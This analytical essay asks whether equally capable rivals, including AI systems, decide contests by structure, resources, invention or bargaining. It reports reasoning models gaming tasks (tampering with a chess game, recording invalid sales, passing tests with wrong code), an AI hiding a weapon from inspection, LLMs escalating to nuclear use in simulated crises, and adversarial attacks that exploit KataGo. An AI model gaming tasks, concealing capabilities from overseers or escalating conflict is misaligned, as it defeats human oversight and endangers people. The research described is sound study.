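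### Do alliances simply follow strength?

Someone who thinks resources decide the contest could accept all this and reply that alliances follow strength. On this view, players choose partners for their strength and the coalition with the most resources wins, so resources still decide the outcome.

Players do seem to respond to strength, but this works against the strongest player. Experienced Diplomacy players often combine to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, so draws are common. In the three-way duel, too, strength determines who shoots at whom, and the best shot is the least likely to survive.

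The evidence from language models is less clear. Duffy and colleagues found that relations between a power and its rivals usually got worse as it gained centres. But the ratings they plot seem to show only how the growing power saw its rivals, so the decline might mean that the leader turned on its neighbours rather than that they united against it.

Other results don't fit the reply. The two versions of DORA played the same game with the same pieces, and their scores depended on whether the other players shared their habits. In the Risk-like game, a model won about half as often when it couldn't negotiate, even though its starting positions were the same.

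Alliances can decide a contest when no party controls more than half of the resources. Suppose two equal rivals control 49% each, a third party controls 2%, and the larger coalition always wins. Any two of them can beat the other, so the party with 2% is as useful an ally as one with 49%, and it could settle a contest between two far stronger rivals. If one rival has 51%, no alliance against it can win, and resources decide the contest.

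## The view that open-ended conflict is not a fixed game

Schaeffer's checkers program has a reply to every legal move, but it can't counter an opponent who cheats by unplugging the computer. In a war or a race to develop technology, nobody enforces a list of legal moves. A side can build a weapon its rival has never heard of, attack something its rival didn't think was part of the contest, or change what counts as winning.

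*Open-ended conflict* has no fixed list of moves, no fixed end and no agreed way of scoring. The argument that board games are a poor guide to it has four premises:

1. The theorems of Zermelo and von Neumann give a contest a value only if its moves, end and scoring are fixed.
2. In open-ended conflict, neither side knows every move that it or its rival could make.
3. A player can't plan for a move it has never thought of, however well it reasons about the moves it knows.
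4. Two equally able players won't necessarily think of the same moves at the same time.

If all four are true, the result between equals can depend on who first finds a move that the other can't answer.

### Games with unawareness

The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory treats everyone as "a chess player of super-human intellectual range" who knows everything that can happen. He thought this removed surprise, which he considered the most powerful element in war. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) quotes the complaint and argues that a newer branch of game theory can answer it with *games with unawareness*, in which a player may not know all the available moves.

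*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives a small example in which Ann can stop the game or let Bob move, and Bob then chooses A or B.

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 1 | 1 |
| Ann continues, Bob plays A | 0 | 2 |
| Ann continues, Bob plays B | 2 | 3 |

If both players know all the moves, Ann continues, Bob plays B, and she gets 2. If Ann has never thought of B, she expects 0 from continuing, so she stops and gets 1, without making any error in reasoning. If she knows about B but thinks there is a probability p that Bob doesn't, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to her, so she should continue only if p is below one half.

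Here Ann's ignorance hurts both players, but in Schipper's main example ignorance hurts only one. An employer can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of only two things the worker might do, and delegating looks better to her in either case, so she delegates. The worker then takes a third option that gives him 10 and her nothing. The next time, she does the job herself. Schipper calls such a game "self-destroying", because playing it rationally changes what a player knows about it. The employer recovers because she gets to play again, which the loser of a war may not.

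A player can also suspect that there are moves it doesn't know about. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", which stands for whatever the opponent might do and includes a guess about the payoff. They compare this guess to the estimate a chess program makes where its search stops. They add that a side that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon might seek peace. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) allows for players who are unaware even of some of their own actions.

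*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete and assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise. An action with a poor known payoff but a good chance of revealing something new appeals to her only when nothing better is available. If rivals behave like this, the losing side will experiment more.

Halpern and Rêgo proved that every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium. The result helps an outside observer who knows all the moves, but it doesn't protect Ann, whose equilibrium strategy is to stop.

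The theory therefore supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that surprises decide contests between equals. Chess engines also fail to foresee most of the consequences of their moves, and they still draw, because what they overlook rarely gives the opponent enough of an advantage to win. So the size of the advantage a new move gives matters as much as whether such a move exists.

### Hide-and-seek

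In 2019 OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. According to OpenAI, the hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching the objects, but both learned to use them over many millions of games.

| Stage | Team | New strategy |
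|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | run away and chase |
| 2 | hiders | build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | seekers | use a ramp to climb into the shelter |
| 4 | hiders | lock the ramps out of reach first |
| 5 | seekers | climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | hiders | lock all the boxes too |

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last. Seekers could ride boxes only because the simulation let them move a box while standing on it, which the researchers hadn't planned. Packt, a technology publisher, describes other exploits. Some hiders used the simulated physics to remove ramps from the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

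Both teams learned by the same method, so the experiment is a fair model of equal rivals whose fortunes change when one of them invents something. But the losing team found a counter to every invention except the last, and it could play millions more games while it searched. Invention also depended on computing power. When OpenAI trained the programs on smaller batches of games, the programs never reached the fourth stage within the number of games allowed.

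### Leaving the board

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models losing to a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for similar behaviour in eight other settings. In one, a model acting as a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model could pass a programming test only by writing code that produced a wrong answer.

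All the leading 2025 models tested broke the spirit of the task at least sometimes in most settings. In a comparison of four pairs of openly available models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning, the training raised the rate of such behaviour by between 32% and 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

A model that tampers with a chess game has stopped playing chess, but it is still playing a larger game in which it can do anything the computer allows. It can win that game even if it would lose at chess. This is weak evidence about equal rivals, because a chess engine doesn't guard the computer it runs on, and an equally capable AI would.

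Rivals who are equal at a familiar game may also be unequal when it changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a simulator that alters Monopoly without warning the programs playing it. Normally a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk alone changes from blue to lime green, its owner can build there immediately, but only a program that understands why colours matter will notice. Kejriwal and Thomas expect programs trained on the ordinary game to fail when the changes are more advanced. Two programs with the same rating at ordinary Monopoly could therefore perform very differently in the altered game.

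### A limit that moved

A recent example of a move that experts had assumed didn't exist comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only small savings that left both exponents unchanged. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower them, and used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were also hard.

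In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that the AI model Claude had discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The new method reduces the work for 3SUM by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that factor is about 1.017, a reduction of less than 2%, which the method's overheads could easily cancel. By this formula, the work would not halve until n reached about 10³⁷⁶. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the reduction is about 0.7%.

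The discovery still supports the second premise. Its main ingredients were a 1981 algebraic identity and a 1982 method of multiplying matrices, so the move had been available for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

The discovery also didn't contradict any theorem. Mathematicians had proved that algorithms restricted to certain operations need about n³ steps to find the shortest paths, and the new algorithm avoids that limit by using other operations. Similarly, a proof that a defence withstands every attack on a list doesn't show that it withstands other attacks.

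One new move can also undermine many results at once. Researchers had built *reductions*, which turn one problem into another, to show that if 3SUM or shortest paths was hard, other problems were too. The same reductions now turn the faster algorithm for one problem into faster algorithms for others. But the corresponding assumption about logical satisfiability, another standard hard problem, is still unrefuted.

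A supposed limit can move without changing much in practice. In a contest with a draw margin, a 2% improvement would probably not change the result.

### The reply from technological maturity

Someone who thinks a contest's structure decides its result can answer that physics and mathematics have fixed rules, even if nobody knows all of them yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological work doesn't stop (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*). At that point, often called *technological maturity*, neither side would have anything left to invent, so the contest would be a fixed game again and its structure would decide the result.

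Small cases give this reply some support. The hide-and-seek researchers conceded that their game's strategies were "inherently bounded". Schipper proved that discovery always ends in a game with finitely many moves, because players never forget a move they have discovered and can see the game in only finitely many ways.

But discovery can end before the players know everything. In another of Schipper's examples, Bob always chooses the option that looks better to him, so he never learns that Ann had a reply to the other option that would have left both of them better off. Similarly, two armed rivals who avoid fighting could settle into a stable standoff in which each has moves the other has never seen.

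Players can know every move in a game and still have more to learn about how to use them. The moves of chess have been public for centuries, and players still find new strategies. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, where they define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if its output keeps getting harder to predict from any fixed amount of past observation, but a longer record always makes that output easier to predict.

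On this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts during its training, although the rules of Go never changed. An agent called AdA, trained on a world with 25 billion possible tasks, was open-ended for only about a month before the surprises tailed off. A conflict could likewise be a fixed game, with the laws of physics as its rules, and still keep surprising both sides.

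Maturity may also never arrive, because Bostrom's conjecture depends on research continuing. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a *singleton*, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. In the past, a country that stopped developing risked being overtaken by one that didn't, but a singleton would have no outside competitor. If one rival won through an early invention and became a singleton, it could end research before the game matured.

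### Before the limit

If equal rivals fight before technological maturity, the result may depend on who discovers a decisive weapon first and how long the lead lasts. Suppose both rivals independently search for the same weapon, each with the same chance of finding it in any month, and the search takes 24 months on average. When one succeeds, the other will need another 24 months on average, because its past searching doesn't improve its chance of success in later months. The chance that the lead lasts at least d months is e^(−d/24).

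| Months needed to use the weapon | Chance that the leader has that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 6 | 78% |
| 12 | 61% |
| 24 | 37% |
| 48 | 14% |

Equally able sides are therefore equally likely to be first, but one can still finish before the other. If each side's rate of discovery is proportional to its resources, its chance of being first equals its share of the total resources, which is the contest success function with m equal to 1. Before maturity, invention can thus depend partly on chance, with better odds for the side that has more resources.

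Papers disagree about how much the winner of this lottery gains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the comparison lacks a precise account of how such dominance would play out. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical, arguing that defenders who fight much as in Biddle's modern system are very hard to break through. An AGI might find the most efficient way past them, but it would still take a lot of resources.

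This argument is good for weapons that the defenders have prepared for. It is weaker for new kinds of attack, because an attacker can choose where and how to fight. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that a single technology that beats every available defence would be enough for an attacker to win.

The fourth premise is the least certain for AI systems. Two systems trained on similar data by similar methods might try the same ideas in nearly the same order, or one could steal the other's discoveries. Either would shorten the lead, perhaps from months to days. Faster research would shorten it too, but that would help the rival only if building and using the weapon sped up less than research did.

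## The view that equals would bargain rather than fight

Suppose two rivals are equally strong and both know it. If they fought a war over everything they dispute, each would have an even chance of winning, and both would lose machines, territory or time. If they split the prize in half instead, each would get what the war would give it on average, without those losses. On this view, two sides capable enough to work this out should settle without a contest.

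Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the argument its standard form and then asked why rational sides might fight anyway.

### The bargaining range

Let the whole prize be worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both therefore prefer peace to war whenever A's share x of the prize satisfies

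p − a < x < p + b.

With equal odds and a loss of 0.1 to each side from fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is a + b, the total loss from war, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting causes any loss.

Fearon's argument requires three assumptions. There must be one true probability that each side would win, even if the sides don't know it. Neither side can prefer an even chance at the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. And the sides must be able to divide the prize as finely as they like.

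The bargaining range depends on the expected result of the war, so the structure of the contest matters even when nobody fights. In the table, the cost stays at 0.1 for each side, and the last two rows come from the contest success function and from Lanchester's equations.

| What a war would be like | A's average result, before costs | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| Equal forces, a coin toss for everything | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
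| Equal forces, a sure stalemate that leaves each with half | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A has 25% more resources, m = 1 | 0.556 | 0.456 to 0.656 |
| A has 25% more resources, Lanchester | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

If the players bargain rather than fight, the other answers about what decides a contest become predictions about the terms of the deal. Someone who thinks the larger force always wins, for example, should expect the smaller side to give up nearly everything without fighting.

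Equal strength doesn't guarantee equal terms. If a war would do 0.3 of damage to B and only 0.1 to A, both sides would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8. If A can also make a single final demand, it can ask for almost 0.8, and B does best to accept.

Chess players also settle when they agree to a draw in a position that neither expects to win, but the comparison is loose. Playing on destroys no points, so the bargaining range, measured in points, shrinks to a single value, and the players gain only by saving effort and avoiding the risk of a blunder. They also can't split the point unevenly, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Most importantly, they don't have to enforce a draw. The game ends when they agree, and neither can resume the attack later from a better position. Rivals with no authority above them have no guarantee that a settlement will hold.

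### Bluffing about strength and resolve

If each side is sure it would win, each demands at least 0.9 of what is at stake, and no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't.

His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain their army would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't share this with the Russians because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan might have ruined it.

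Sides that agree about their strength can still end up fighting. Suppose the odds are even, war would cost A 0.1, and it would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. Only B knows which. A makes one demand:

- If A demands just under 0.6, B always accepts.
- If A demands just under 0.9, B accepts when its cost is 0.4 and fights when its cost is 0.1. A gets about 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65.

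A does better with the larger demand, even though it brings a 50% chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say so whether or not it was true.

Advanced AI might remove the secrecy. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that each AI could hand over a copy of itself for inspection. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

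Others expect AI to make the secrecy worse. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can find a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that humans and AIs may analyse the same information differently. He is writing about conflict between humans and AIs, and his point about analysis is weaker for two AIs with similar training.

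*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) objects more generally that these failures come from incentives, so greater ability may not fix them by default. Clifton concedes that it might be impossible to establish how willing a complex AI is to fight without simulations that need a lot of computing power. Inspecting a copy of an AI would also probably reveal what it wants more easily than what it owns, since the AI could delete its memory of a hidden weapon before handing over the copy.

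### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other can still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose the prize yields 1 every round, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. A and B are equal now, but from the next round on A would win a war with probability 0.6. A war reduces each side's total by 1. In each round A demands a share, and B accepts or fights.

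If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war will be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so A can hold B to 0.3 a round from then on. Even if A gives B everything in the first round, B gets only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it attacks at once. An even split in every round would have been worth 5 to each side, but A cannot commit to one.

In Fearon's general version, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. B attacks if

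δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)².

With the numbers above, the tipping point is p₂ ≈ 0.57. Equal rivals can therefore go to war over a fairly small expected change. B isn't afraid that A will attack it later. It is afraid of the peace it would have to accept. (A large advantage from striking first can also leave no agreement that both sides would keep.)

This is where AI looks most dangerous. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow in sudden jumps, partly because AI systems may improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* says that a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier treaties. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a country in that position trying to convince its rival that it won't abuse the advantage. The rival can't see the country's intentions and has to decide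 whether to attack first.

AI might also supply the missing guarantee. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one side can make alone from those that need everyone's consent, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. Clifton describes a joint commitment called a *value handshake*, in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might make its promises believable by rewriting its own goals in a way others could at least partly observe. Fearon's simpler remedy is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength.

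These remedies could arrive too late. Clifton notes that building a more transparent successor may take time, which a rival could use to get ahead. AIs might also be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect each other or bind themselves.

### Committing first

An AI that can make its promises believable can do the same for its threats. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.6 of what is at stake, B's best reply is to accept 0.4. But B can reason the same way. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.2 and they fight.

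*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies a game in which players can pay to commit to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy the surplus. When they bargain only once, a player who commits always demands everything. Over repeated rounds, making greedy demands has a downside if the last agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation.

Clifton treats this as the hardest problem for very capable AIs, because even if both sides are honest and perfectly credible, each must choose its commitments without knowing the other's. One remedy is a chain of fallback rules. If the demands clash, both sides move to another bargaining procedure before anyone fights. Another remedy is a *surrogate goal*. The designers make an AI respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to threats against what its owner values, so that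 carrying out a threat does little damage.

A better ability to make binding commitments would prevent the war in the example of the rising rival, but it could cause a war between two sides that race to commit first. Clifton warns that a partial improvement might do net harm by encouraging more threats.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that such cases explain much, because the sides can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

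Two equal AIs that each wanted sole control of the world could likewise toss a coin, which would give them the same odds as a war without the damage. But the loser of the toss would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.4 to it, so it would want to fight. This is why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. AIs that could bind themselves to accept the result of the toss would not have this problem.

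An AI might also not mind the losses from fighting. Clifton thinks it unlikely that either side would lose nothing in a war, but spite or a taste for risk would narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. Training that rewards an AI for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well, could make it spiteful.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it. It compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a coin landed heads. So even if equals usually settle, chance could decide which disputes end in fighting.

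### Language models in negotiations

Researchers have started to test these ideas on language models. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and price with a seller who didn't.

The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took an average of about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Under the experiment's assumptions about the cost of delay, the extra rounds wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. Stronger models bargained for longer than weaker ones but found better deals. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest group never did.

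Two copies of the same model didn't always split the gains equally. The buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The split depended most on how patient each side was instructed to be, which fits the idea that the structure of the bargaining determines how the gains are divided.

This is good evidence that models can strike a deal despite private information, but it is poor evidence about war. Models that failed to agree lost only the trade, and neither side could attack the other or break the contract.

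### Language models in simulated crises

The results look very different without enforcement. In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), players choose in each round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is attacking alone, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is being the only one not to attack. Four models played 20 games of each version.

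| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Messages helped even though they weren't binding. The last row matches the prediction of backward induction, which is that both players should attack in round ten and therefore in every earlier round. But the players had nothing to divide and couldn't sign a treaty, so the game tests what happens when commitment is impossible, not whether equals would find a bargain.

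In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models far more choice. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

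Each model also played one game against itself, which is the closest the study comes to a contest between equals.

| Model on both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, but that restraint depended on the setting. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, because it escalated sharply as time ran out.

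Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training might make concession harder to learn than escalation. A simpler explanation is that the game was zero-sum. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won, so a side that conceded lost territory and gained nothing lasting. The study also included so few games that it is weak evidence about how often any of these models would escalate.

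Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested eight models on many versions of 151 scenarios, running each version five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of the escalation answers, but all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt stressed American coercion, and a legal framing reduced escalation.

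Choices this unstable are weak evidence of how a much stronger system would act. None of the crisis games let the players inspect each other's code or sign a binding treaty, and the hope for peace between AIs rests mostly on those two abilities.

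## How close superhuman play is to perfect play

Two equal players may draw because neither makes mistakes, or because both make mistakes too small to change the result. Top chess engines draw nearly every game from a balanced opening, but the draws alone don't show which reason applies. Players who almost never err would get the result of perfect play in any game, while players who rely on a wide draw margin would get it only in games that have one. In Go with a half-point komi, which rules out draws, their small mistakes could decide who wins.

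The rules of a game can decide the result between equally strong players only if mistakes are rare or harmless. Otherwise, the result depends on which player makes them.

A match between two versions of Stockfish helps separate the two reasons. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from two sets of openings, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Each row covers 35,840 game pairs.

| Openings | Stockfish 17 won the pair | Tied | Stockfish 14 won the pair |
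|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary three-move openings | 38% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Unbalanced openings | 85% | 15% | 0.5% |

Stockfish 14 is far stronger than any human, and from ordinary openings it usually held the newer version to a tie. From openings near the border between a draw and a win, it lost most of the pairs. It was presumably making inferior moves in both sets, but from ordinary openings the draw margin was wide enough that many of them didn't lose the game. For that engine, at least, a wide margin explains a good part of the draws.

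### Longer thinking and endgame tables

A nearly perfect engine has few mistakes left for extra thinking time to remove. One way to test this is to have an engine play a copy of itself that gets twice as much time. *Experiments*, on the computer chess site rebel13.nl, reports a 2018 test of this kind with Stockfish 9. Doubling the time added 109 Elo points at 40 moves in 15 seconds, but only 45 at 40 moves in 20 minutes, in a match of 100 games.

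rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, from October 2021, covers Stockfish 14 and ten other engines. Fruit 2.1, in the table for comparison, is about 1,000 points weaker.

| Average seconds per move | Stockfish 14, Elo gain | Stockfish 14, draws | Fruit 2.1, Elo gain | Fruit 2.1, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 38 | 84% | 121 | 39% |
| 4 against 2 | 35 | 83% | 114 | 38% |
| 8 against 4 | 15 | 88% | 124 | 36% |
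| 16 against 8 | 24 | 89% | 112 | 44% |

The strong engine gains much less from extra time than the weak one, as it should if it is closer to perfect. But draws pull every rating difference towards zero, so the Elo figures overstate how close it is. The scores and draw rates imply that the slower-playing copy of Stockfish 14 won 84% of the decisive games in the first match and 81% in the last. Extra time was still a large advantage whenever a game had a winner, and there were simply fewer winners. Rarer mistakes would produce this pattern, and so would mistakes that had merely shrunk below the draw margin. (The samples are also small. The sixteen-second copy played 1,000 games in all, spread over four opponents.)

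Some mistakes also persist when an engine has more time to think. In games with ten seconds a side, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, and with a minute a side it needed about sixteen times as long. Stockfish 17 judges positions better, and extra time made up for that difference less effectively in the longer games.

Endgame tables provide a cleaner test because their answers are exact. Stockfish's developers measured how much each version gained from consulting tables that cover every position with up to six pieces. Versions 7 to 11 gained about 16 Elo points. Version 12, the first with a neural network, gained 7, and version 15 gained 2.7. These games began from unbalanced openings, so small mistakes were more likely than usual to change the result.

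Access to perfect play in positions with six or fewer pieces therefore barely improved Stockfish 15's results. This is good evidence that it plays such endings nearly perfectly, at least when they affect the result, but weak evidence about the rest of the game, since an engine can often search a simple ending to its conclusion. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked the engine Leela more directly by counting its wrong moves in endings with three and four pieces. Nobody can do that for a position with twenty pieces, because no table of perfect play covers it.

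Stockfish is still improving, though more slowly at longer time controls. Version 18's rating is 227 points higher than version 12's in the fastest games and 135 points higher in the slowest (Computer Chess Index, 2026). Version 19 has since improved on version 18.

*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition of an opening analysis for Go on the small 9x9 board, made with KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The new edition contains about 70% more data than the last one. Most of the lines that the old edition rated as draws are still rated as draws, and the maker knows of no major opening that the extra analysis refuted. Deeper in the game, however, many positions changed from a win to a loss.

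The stable openings suggest that the analysis is converging on the right answer. But KataGo did all of the analysis, and Go researchers have found a mistake that it makes however long it searches. Such a mistake would remain in every edition.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing itself. The attacker started from random play and trained against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. When the attacker looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

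The attacker first learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained a new attacker.

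The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group of stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the whole ring.

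This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert in the group, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine is much weaker than Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but in ordinary play even Shin needs a handicap against KataGo. Shin beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds,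 according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

A program can therefore be very strong on average and still be highly exploitable. KataGo beats every human who plays normally, but the opponent best suited to beat it wins at least 97 games in 100, so its worst-case result is almost as bad as a random player's. Two copies of KataGo share the weakness and neither plays to exploit it, so their games against each other would not reveal it. The program had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

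Training the attacking program took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, so a rival with equal resources could easily do it. Getting access to the opponent would be harder. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, which few rivals would allow in a war. Clifton's proposal for avoiding war would allow it, because each AI would hand over a copy of itself for inspection. The attack is weaker without access, but the program still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs it had never practiced against.

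### How well the repairs work

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Repair | What changed | New attacker's wins at 65,536 search steps |
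|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo trained on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | attacker and defender took turns improving, nine times over | 42% |
| A different network | a transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

All three of these attackers still used a version of the cyclic attack. Their rings differed in size, position and contents, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. An amateur who learns the idea can apply it to every ring, while the repaired programs seem to have learned only particular kinds of ring.

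Another new attacker used a different trick against the KataGo network trained on practice positions. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 search steps, even though KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that another attacker, aimed at KataGo's December 2023 network, won 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. Deep search therefore helps more now than it did against the original attack.

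Combining convolutional layers with a transformer may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design significantly reduced the attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable.

The newest network tested in these studies dates from May 2024, so they don't cover the larger and stronger one that the KataGo project adopted in April 2026. Blocking a known attack takes little effort, and more practice against more kinds of attack might eventually remove the vulnerability. In tests so far, each repair has stopped the old attacker but failed, at least in part, against a new one.

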